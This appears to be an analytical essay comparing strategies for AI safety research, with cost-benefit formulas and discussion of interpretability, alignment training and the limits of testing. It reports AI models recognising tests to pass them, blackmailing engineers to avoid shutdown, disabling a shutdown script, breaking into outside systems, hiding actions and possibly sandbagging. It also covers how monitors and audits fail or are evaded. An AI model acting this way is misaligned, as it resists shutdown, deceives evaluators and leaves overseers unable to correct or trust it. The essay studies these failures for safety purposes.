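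Anthropic's recent staffing decisions partly support the simpler, commercial version of the argument. In November 2026 the company postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. A few outside researchers doing similar work would add little. The staffing decisions support the broader version less, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. But the delay came only four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, when the whole industry was paying more attention to such risks.

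Replacement weakens the case for reserve methods too. After a serious accident, companies would presumably spend heavily on them, so earlier researchers contribute a head start. But a head start is worth much more for a method that needs years of basic research than for one a company could build in three months. A researcher choosing between projects could ask how long a well-funded company would need to do each from scratch.

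### False comfort

In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* (2024), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth compares the field to the drunk in an old joke who searches for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He argues that people who try the hard problems see little progress, and many switch to easier ones. Visible progress attracts money and newcomers, so the field fills up with people working on easy problems. This is another selection effect, and it also misleads people outside the field, who see a lot of activity and assume that the hard problems are being solved.

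Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, goes much further in *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble* (2026), comparing current safety research to psychoanalysis. Safety teams put a model into various situations, learn about its quirks and hope to predict what its successors will do. Shapira expects this to fail, and draws an analogy with computer hardware. Faults in early computers' vacuum tubes showed up in the results, but as hardware matured, its details stopped mattering to users, and nobody now predicts a program's behaviour by studying transistors. In Shapira's view, a mature AI would be extremely good at steering events towards an outcome, and facts about an older model's personality would not help anyone control it. Until then, Shapira argues, the research reassures regulators, executives and the researchers themselves.

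The analogy does not fully support Shapira's argument. We can predict little about what a modern computer will do from its transistors, but a great deal from its program. A powerful AI would still get its goals from somewhere, and if training supplies them, research on how training shapes goals could stay useful after the quirks have gone. It is more convincing to argue only that findings about one model may not hold for the next, and that ordinary use cannot test the dangerous case.

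Anthropic was nearly falsely reassured by its existing alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, on which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. As Nanda and colleagues recount, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The 0% figure was clearly wrong, but the true rate may not be 8% either, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and such interventions can have side effects.

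The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports a related finding by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Safety training made OpenAI's reasoning models say more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed these remarks and fewer when they added them. Some of the training's apparent benefit may therefore have come from models behaving well only when they thought they were being tested.

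These cases support the critics' diagnosis, but researchers at AI companies discovered both problems by studying current models. Lindsey's team found one of them with a simple interpretability technique during a pre-release audit. Someone who avoided current models on principle would have missed it.

### Two interpretability teams change direction

Interpretability is a useful test of the selection argument. Google DeepMind's team turned away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely in December 2025, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Both companies sell AI, so critics can reasonably ask whether commercial needs led the teams to favour work with quick returns.

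Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind point instead to disappointing results. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each feature would stand for one recognisable concept. The team measured progress by how accurately a few active features could rebuild the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would make the tool useful, and the remaining error showed no sign of disappearing.

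Practical tasks were more informative. The team predicted that classifiers built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but this was mostly false. Results were also poor on unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a model. In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, the direction from a single pair of prompts worked better than anything the sparse autoencoders supplied. The autoencoders did help researchers discover things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

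This history complicates the selection argument. For months, the field worked on improving a metric because it was measurable, although no company was waiting to adopt the result. Long-term research can also pursue what is easy to measure instead of what is useful. The DeepMind team learned from practical tasks that it had been doing this.

The team now ties its work to proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal involving future ones. Researchers can follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, but should then show that what they learned helps with some task. They also try simple methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down, so the team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown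 took absolute precedence, the model complied every time.

The team also particularly values work that produces results within two to five years, because it thinks human-level AI may arrive by then. It would want quick feedback even if such AI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge, for example, the risk that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They also accept that short deadlines may prevent some breakthroughs, and they disagree with one another about how much basic science to do. They want part of the field to continue doing basic science, but think that researchers already do too much because they enjoy it.

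Ngo doubts that anyone can plan important discoveries this way. Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and a demand for results within ten years might have put them off. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that interpretability research takes extra effort because it studies a model's internals, yet has to compete with methods that ignore them. The research that survives is the work that beats those methods, not necessarily the work that produces the most understanding.

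Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued for the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), though not on behalf of the team. One of Gao's two main reasons for wanting full understanding is that a model's behaviour often fits several explanations, such as that it is honest or that it is scheming. Gao compares this to fixing a program. A programmer can print a few values and guess what went wrong, but using a debugger to look directly at what the program is doing often reveals that several assumptions were false.

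Gao's other reason is that future AI will probably look very different from current models. People who know why a fix works have a better idea of when it will stop working, while those who only know that it works may get no warning. Gao thinks that many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and that their supporters are hoping they last long enough.

Gao also denies that the ambitious programme lacks feedback. Researchers can check an account of a behaviour by disabling every part of the model that the account leaves out and seeing whether the behaviour still occurs. Measures like this show progress. In 2022 the best-known account of a simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words) with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about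 half a dozen channels and neurons.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Gao's team trained new models designed to be easier to understand, whereas the 2022 work explained an existing one. The next big target is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures that Gao's field can think of. Researchers have little reason to use those measures in a paper, since harder tests make results look less impressive. This incentive has nothing to do with adoption by companies either.

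One commenter objected that no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that relaxing "full understanding" to something achievable makes the goal much like pragmatic interpretability. Another defended Gao, arguing that pragmatic tools can achieve only so much. If developers train a model until a detector stops flagging it, they may teach it to hide the evidence. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause instead.

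Lindsey gives more immediate reasons for Anthropic's change. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions, and someone has to find out why. Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so developers have a greater need for tools that inspect internal activity. The team had also found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. It still does some basic science, particularly on how models think and how the effects of training spread to new situations.

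Both teams mostly moved towards faults that customers rarely see, which is evidence that commercial selection does not explain these changes. DeepMind's leading example is a model that behaves well because it recognises a test, and Anthropic is concentrating on misaligned thinking that models do not write down. Anthropic's incident investigations have some commercial value, because they help the company explain itself to the public, but they also concern the kind of behaviour that safety researchers have worried about for years.

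It is less clear how much the earlier failures proved. Seven weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had misread its evidence. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers took this as a sign that networks pack unrelated ideas together. Cammarata noticed that the neuron responds to V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

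If Cammarata is right, understanding a whole network may be easier than some pragmatic shortcuts, such as looking for one vague concept like deception, because each neuron that researchers explain limits what the others could mean. As Zvi relays the argument, "deception" probably has finer structure that researchers would miss if they looked only for the broad concept.

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, thinks Cammarata defines "a single meaning" too loosely and that the work does not significantly change the overall picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Part of the rise from 1.7% to 70% may come from a looser standard. Even a full list of what individual neurons do would not show what they do together. A neuron for pointed objects could be harmless alone but contribute to a dangerous plan when another neuron is active.

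On balance, the two teams' decisions look more like a reasonable response to failed methods and urgent problems than like commercial drift. March's model still gives reason for concern about two leading teams moving in the same direction within a year. If sparse autoencoders failed because they were poor tools, rather than because full understanding is out of reach, fewer people are now in a position to find out. Gao's team and Goodfire reduce that risk somewhat, and Nanda and colleagues would not want everyone to follow them.

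### Training on reasons

Anthropic's work on blackmail is the best evidence against the claim that adoption leads to shallow fixes. In 2025 the company published tests in which models from several developers, acting as agents in fictional companies, sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. The fault was visible and embarrassing, so if the claim were right, we would expect a quick patch. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic did about it.

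The researchers first tried the obvious patch, which was to generate thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, keep the transcripts in which the model behaved well, and train Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This helped surprisingly little. They then told the model, as it wrote the transcripts, to think carefully about the role of AI, be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training so that the new model would learn to reason this way without them. The results were much better.

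In their most efficient dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around some form of oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the model gives advice. The model has no tools and no reason to protect itself, and the scenarios do not resemble the tests at all. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

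| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with fuller reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

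Training on the advice data achieved the same result as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on the advice data also scored best overall for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment.

After drafting each answer, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why, and rewrote the answer to fit. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, close to where it had started, so advice alone made little difference. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered far more than the type of conversation.

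The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave well. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, on a smaller type of model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

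So the most effective method needed few resources, and it improved behaviour well beyond the situations in the training data. Anthropic adopted it and has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. We would not expect this if a strict version of the selection argument were true.

A weaker version of the argument would hold, because Anthropic released the shallow fix first. It trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both production models, on scenarios resembling the tests. Sonnet 4.5 then had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 later did. Kutasov and colleagues call training on such scenarios risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They noticed the difference because they also used measures that the training did not target, and a company that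 checked only the fault it was trying to fix would have stopped at the Sonnet 4.5 fix.

The case also gives some support to replacement. Anthropic had a strong reason to fix a widely reported fault in its own product, and it used its own staff, models and training systems to find the better method.

Kutasov and colleagues tested the method mostly on small and medium-sized models, and they do not fully understand why it works. They do not expect it to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating. Even Opus 4.5 answers differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself, which suggests that it has not fully taken on the character that the training describes. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training still "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only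 in narrow contexts.

Better reasoning can also be falsely reassuring. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, refused to blackmail the engineer and gave an ethical justification without mentioning a test. But when Anthropic translated its internal activity into text, the result included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The Decoder reports that this tool found signs of test recognition more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, though in most of them the model almost never mentioned a test. The translations can be wrong, and a model can suspect a test and still mean what it says. But a model that has learned to give good reasons may give them whether or not they determine its actions, so its explanation alone cannot show how deep the fix goes.

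## What the disagreement turns on, in numbers

Two people could agree about everything that happened with Anthropic's classifiers and its blackmail fix and still choose different projects. A reserve method might remove far more risk than a deployed one but never get used. Writing each option as a product of a few factors makes it easier to find the ones in dispute:

**Value of a reserve method** = chance of a crisis in time × chance that companies choose the method if they fully trust it × share of risk it removes if mature × maturity factor × trust factor

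**Value of work on a deployed method** = chance of adoption × share of risk removed × fraction that would not have been done anyway × carry-over

Both results are shares of the total risk of an AI catastrophe. If that risk is 10%, a value of 0.08 means cutting it by 0.8 percentage points, to 9.2%.

A crisis comes in time if it happens before any irreversible catastrophe and leaves enough time to deploy the method. The maturity factor is the fraction of the intended protection that the method delivers at that point. For example, a hurriedly activated method that stops 60% of attacks instead of the intended 95% has a maturity factor of about 0.63. A trust factor of 0.5 means doubts make decision-makers half as likely to choose the method. Carry-over is the fraction of the everyday benefit that survives in a crisis.

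### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a crisis comes early enough to matter, and a 50% chance that companies would then choose a reserve method they fully trusted. If mature, the method would remove 40% of the risk. With no gap in maturity or trust, the expected share of the risk removed is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8%.

The deployed method has an 80% chance of adoption and removes 10% of the risk, but companies would have done half the work anyway. With full carry-over, its value is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04.

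The reserve method is therefore worth more than the deployed method until maturity × trust falls below 0.5. A reserve method with 0.7 for each has a product of 0.49, so it is already worth slightly less. At 0.5 each, it is worth 0.02, clearly less than the deployed method, but if carry-over is also 0.5, the deployed method is worth 0.02 too. With these numbers, the reserve method is worth more whenever maturity × trust is more than half the carry-over.

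| Maturity × trust | Value of the reserve method | Carry-over at which the deployed method ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | cannot tie |
| 0.6 | 0.048 | cannot tie |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.2 |

A trial could reverse the ranking. If it raised maturity × trust from 0.25 to 0.6, the reserve method would be worth 0.048, more than the deployed method even with full carry-over. But anyone deciding whether to run the trial should count only the increase of 0.028, which is more than the value of working on the deployed method only if carry-over is below 0.7.

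The two sides can agree on every number except maturity, trust and carry-over and still reach very different estimates of what each method is worth. Someone impressed by how much the classifiers changed after their first version might put maturity and trust at 0.4 each and carry-over at 0.9, which makes the deployed method almost three times as valuable as the reserve method. Someone who worries about models that behave well only in tests might put maturity and trust at 0.8 each and carry-over at 0.3, which makes the reserve method more than four times as valuable as the deployed one.

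### What the formulas leave out

The calculation reduces only the deployed method's value to account for work that would have happened anyway, although the same issue affects reserve methods. If companies would have done half of the reserve method's research in time after an accident, even with no earlier effort, its best value drops to 0.04 and is no longer higher than the deployed method's.

The factors are also correlated, and multiplying separate averages works only if they are independent. If one step makes another more likely, the chance of both is higher than the product of two separate estimates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an essay that multiplies the chances of many steps, drew this objection in its comments. According to the reply, the steps are strongly correlated, but the estimates already account for this. For instance, the essay's 46% for chip production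 would have been much lower as a stand-alone forecast.

Reserve methods probably benefit if companies are more likely to choose them in the same crises that leave time to raise maturity × trust. For example, there could be two equally likely kinds of crisis. In one, governments act firmly, so companies have a 0.9 chance of choosing the method and enough time to raise maturity × trust to 0.8. In the other, the race continues, and these figures are 0.1 and 0.2. Each figure averages 0.5 across the two crises, and using those averages gives a value of 0.04. Calculating the value for each crisis and then averaging gives 0.059, almost 50% more.

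For deployed methods, the correlation probably runs the other way, because the methods companies adopt most readily are often ones they would have built themselves. Suppose half of the possible projects are certain to be adopted but 0.2 of the work is additional, while the other half have a 0.6 chance of adoption and 0.8 of the work is additional. The average chance of adoption is still 0.8 and the average additional share is still 0.5, but the value falls from 0.04 to 0.034.

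Splitting a question into more steps also tends to lower the answer, because people are often reluctant to give any step a probability close to 1. This mistake is known as the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who put 0.7 for every factor would get 0.17 for the reserve method and 0.24 for the deployed method, only because the reserve method has five factors and the deployed method has four.

Work on a deployed method can also develop parts that a reserve method needs. A company that runs classifiers has to build systems for logging, alerts and human review, and a more expensive monitor could use the same systems. If this raised the reserve method's maturity × trust by 0.1, the deployed work would be worth 0.008 more, which is a fifth of its highest value in the example.

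Sometimes one method works only if the other does, so adding up their separate values makes little sense. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, and Thomas Larsen for a responsible company with a small lead over its competitors. The company does not fully trust its AI systems, so it keeps them under control while they do safety research. Once they are capable enough to automate that research, the company pauses and tries to make them trustworthy enough to manage further development themselves. The alignment work can't be finished if the controls fail early on, and the controls will only have delayed the problem if the alignment work fails.

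Finally, neither formula can give a negative value, although a safety method can do harm. A company that trusts an unfinished method too much may run a model it would otherwise have kept switched off.

### How political will changes the terms

Several of these factors depend on how much governments and companies will give up for safety. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the possibilities by political will and the time it buys. Despite the title, there are five:

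| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its lead on safety | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Whatever the team can do with limited computing |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D, which is roughly the current situation, and 75% under Plan E. By July 2026 the estimate for Plan A had risen to about 19%, while Plan D stayed at about 45%. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would therefore remove about 58% of the risk, down from 84% in the original estimates.

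Those percentages cover everything people would do with an extra decade, so assuming that a single method removes 40% of the risk now looks optimistic. If we reduce the 40% in the same proportion as Greenblatt's estimate, it becomes about 27%, and a fully mature and trusted reserve method is worth about 0.055. A reserve method would then need maturity × trust of about 0.73, instead of 0.5, to match the deployed method with full carry-over.

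The estimates also suggest that methods needing few staff and little computing can achieve a lot. Going from Plan E to Plan D lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, compared with 26 points from Plan D to the revised Plan A. A small team with limited computing can't use more demanding methods, so most of those 30 points would have to come from less demanding ones. The comparison is rough, because it uses the original figure for Plan E and companies that employ such a team probably differ in other ways too. Still, Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better, and emphasised the role of AI companies' staff and leaders.

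#### How likely companies are to choose a costly method

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, develops Plan A into a detailed scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Some of the plan letters have changed meaning. According to Zvi's summary in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Plan B now means fighting China, including through sabotage, and Plan D is a race to superintelligence.

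80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, gives the scenario team's estimate of the chance of Plan A or something similar as 5–20%. In the worked example, the chance of a crisis in time multiplied by the chance of choosing the method is 0.2, the top of that range. If a reserve method were so costly that companies would use it only under Plan A, then at a 5% chance of Plan A even a perfect version would be worth only 0.02. A perfect version would need a 10% chance of Plan A to match the deployed method's 0.04.

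This may be slightly too pessimistic, because a method might also be useful under a weaker agreement. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Greenblatt agrees that Plan A is unlikely but thinks partial or badly executed versions would still help, since verification and strong transparency would accomplish a lot on their own.

Under Plan C, the delay a safety method causes matters even more. Kokotajlo says in the interview that safety measures could delay the US by no more than a few months, or China would win the race. A method that added a year to development would have almost no chance of being used, however mature it was. The leader could offer its solution to competitors, but *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* warns that those racing hard would reject one that slowed them down too much. They might also overtake a leader that put too much effort into safety. Competitors would use a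 solution that caused little delay, so research that makes a reserve method faster to apply can raise its value even if the method works no better than before.

#### Maturity and carry-over under each plan

Under Plan A, companies and governments would have years to finish an immature method, so work done now would probably not determine whether they have it. Under Plan C, they would have a few months at most, so a method that needs years of development has to be nearly ready beforehand. Preparation is therefore probably most valuable for methods that take years to develop but require little enough time and computing for one company to adopt them.

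Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough to solve alignment, even with help from expert-level AI systems. One reason is that a capable misaligned model might hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so developers could not simply test it, find the problem and try again. Another is that delays from safety measures would add up, especially if developers had to stop and redo training several times on the way to superintelligence. Even under Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, fairly close to Greenblatt's revised estimate of takeover risk.

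A slowdown could help deployed methods as well. In the scenario, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that these would be similar enough to current systems for today's alignment techniques to keep mostly working. In case they didn't, developers would keep the systems in closely guarded data centres. In an unrestricted race, the same techniques would soon have to work on much stronger models, so they would probably carry over less well. More political will therefore raises the value of both kinds of work and doesn't automatically favour the reserve method.

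The post also describes how the pause could lead to safety methods that are far from ready now. In the best case, the expert-level systems would help replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind. Researchers could then prove that it was aligned or at least accepted correction, but few companies in a race could wait for that.

### Three questions of fact

The chance of a crisis in time depends partly on how fast AI develops. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Anyone who shares that view should give a low value to a reserve method that needs five years of preparation, unless they expect a slowdown. Forecasts of this kind will stay uncertain, but companies' records and the history of other fields provide evidence on three questions that could decide the result:

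- **Carry-over:** how much of a method's everyday performance survives in a crisis?
- **Maturity without deployment:** how far can researchers develop and test a method before any company relies on it?
- **Choice in a crisis:** do decision-makers adopt an unused remedy, or do they turn to what they already know?

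## Does a good record in ordinary use carry over to a crisis?

A safety method that has worked a thousand times in a row deserves some trust, but basic statistics limits how much, even if a crisis would resemble those thousand occasions.

### What a clean record proves

Let p be the chance that a method fails on any one use, and assume that the uses are independent. The chance of n uses without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes, so we can ask how large p could be before a run this good had only a 5% chance of happening:

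(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

After 1,000 uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or about one failure in 333 uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 uses are too few to show that. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 uses without a failure, or about 474,000 with one failure.

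A popular chatbot handles that many conversations quickly, but most of them do not test its safeguards, so n should count only the occasions when something would have gone wrong without the method. If one conversation in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, collecting 300,000 attempts would take 30 billion conversations. For a safeguard against a model that tries to seize control of a data centre, n may still be close to zero. The occasions also have to be independent, so a red-teamer who sends 200 variations on one jailbreak has run closer to one test than to 200.

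The record also includes only the failures that someone notices. If monitors notice only half of them, 1,000 uses without a recorded failure support a bound of 0.6% instead of 0.3%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a company can miss failures even when it searches for them. Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

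### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

The best-known argument about these limits concerns aircraft and nuclear plants. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

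They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should conclude after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run cleanly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the wait, but most of the confidence would then come from those beliefs. Someone who wants an even chance of a million clean hours after testing for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts.

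Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less over time. In test data from a military-style command and control system, the estimated time between failures rose 3.6-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. Common faults show up early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

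A fix can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program has to come partly from another long run without failures. Improving a safety method likewise makes its past record weaker evidence that it works. Anthropic can retrain a classifier within hours, for example, but the new version has not yet built up its own record in use.

AI companies can accumulate operating hours much more easily because they run a great many copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted a similar change in their own field, where cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They still stood by their basic message, because with more testing the main doubts are about the test itself, such as whether it reproduces real conditions and recognises a failure. They also denied having set a universal numerical limit on what testing can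 show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can feasibly collect.

These calculations all assume that future use resembles past use. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability at one site from its record at the other. An engineer can load a bridge well beyond its expected traffic and infer that ordinary traffic is safe, but software usually has no single measure of stress like weight. A program that passes a test that looks hard may therefore still fail one that looks easier.

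### The first real opportunity

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AI's good record in ordinary use will stop carrying over at the point when failure becomes fatal. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development at the point where AI systems become able to kill everyone or to resist correction. Before that point, developers can survive a failed test. After it, alignment has to work already, but developers can have tested it only on systems that could do neither.

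In their example, you are thinking of making a colleague called Bob dictator of your country. You could first make him the pretend dictator of a town and watch for abuses of power. But the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse to give him the job, so you learn little from his good behaviour there about what he would do with an army.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that testing an AI by tricking it into believing it has a real chance to take over works only if the AI is weak enough to fall for the trick. The AI that matters would find a real weapon or escape route for itself and understand it in detail. Reading the AI's internal activity does not avoid the problem, because developers would have to rely on an untested theory of how its thinking changes as it becomes more capable.

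They add a comparison with physics. Newton's mechanics passed a huge number of tests, but it would give wrong results if used to plan a delivery to another star at close to the speed of light. Before relativity, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

The argument shows that nobody can run the decisive test in advance, but not how much conditions change in the untested step. Newton's mechanics worked far beyond the conditions in which people first tested it, and engineers still use it to send probes to other planets. But nobody could have learned from its past success alone where it would stop working. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that physicists had a precise theory, whereas AI developers have mostly found methods that seem to work.

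### How tests and monitors wear out

A good record can also become a weaker guide to a crisis well before any such point. Anthropic's "bumpers" essay concedes that repeated audits gradually select for models that pass them. Passing after several failures is therefore weaker evidence than passing the first time, even if the audit itself has not got worse.

For example, suppose a developer thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case 10% of training runs produce a misaligned model, or hard, in which case 90% do. The audit catches 90% of misaligned models and never flags an aligned one. The developer retrains until a model passes.

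| Failed audits before a model passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 5 | 47% |

Each failure suggests that alignment is hard, and if so, almost half the models that pass are misaligned models that the audit missed. In practice the result could be worse, because developers choose their changes in response to the audit, and hiding a fault helps a model pass as much as removing it does. Anthropic's essay suggests that a developer with many excellent, varied audits might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three audits and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many.

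A monitor can also become less effective as models change, even if no one trains against it. Written reasoning, for example, is a poorer guide to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 than it was to their predecessors. If a monitor catches 90% of the harmful plans that a model writes out, and the model writes out 95% of its harmful plans, the monitor catches about 86% of all the harmful plans. If the model writes out only 60%, the monitor catches 54%. An evaluation that uses only written plans would give 90% in both cases.

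Training can add to the problem if it rewards models for how their reasoning looks. According to a heading in Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic exposed written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Under such pressure, a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does.

Anthropic also warns that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers think. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company worries models may understand how it monitors them and could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. A low score could then mean that a model either lacks an ability or is hiding it.

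### Methods that fail together

Companies try to protect themselves by using several methods at once. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate stays at 10%.

Even separately built methods usually have partly correlated failures. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same program. Combining the versions improved reliability much less than it would have if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures were independent, both would miss 1 attack in 10,000. But if 2% of attacks are hard, and each monitor independently misses half of those and none of the rest, both miss 1 attack in 200. The pair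 then fails 50 times as often, even though each monitor still misses 1% of attacks.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses of this kind in seven ways of aligning AI. They compared the methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, and decided by argument, without experiments, which methods were vulnerable to which conditions. One condition is that developers won't pay the safety cost. The other six are:

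- AI capabilities jump suddenly or become extreme.
- Models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Models draw dangerous lessons from alignment training.

| Method | Is safety cost a likely barrier? | Other failure conditions, out of six |
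|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | No | 5 |
| Training on written principles | No | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training (a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model) | No | 6 |
| Debate | Unclear | 5 |
| Representation engineering (adjusting concepts in a model's internal activity) | No | 2 |
| Scientist AI (a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals) | Yes | 0, with 2 unclear |
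| Iterated amplification (people split up tasks for AI systems, then train a stronger system on the results) | Yes | 1 |

The three cheap training methods in the first rows share almost all their weaknesses, so combining them adds less protection than combining three methods with different weaknesses would. The two clearly expensive methods avoid most of these weaknesses. Dung and Mai therefore recommend researching methods that fail in different ways from the leading ones, even if they fail more often, and keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if current training started producing models that resist being shut down, developers could switch to training designed to avoid this.

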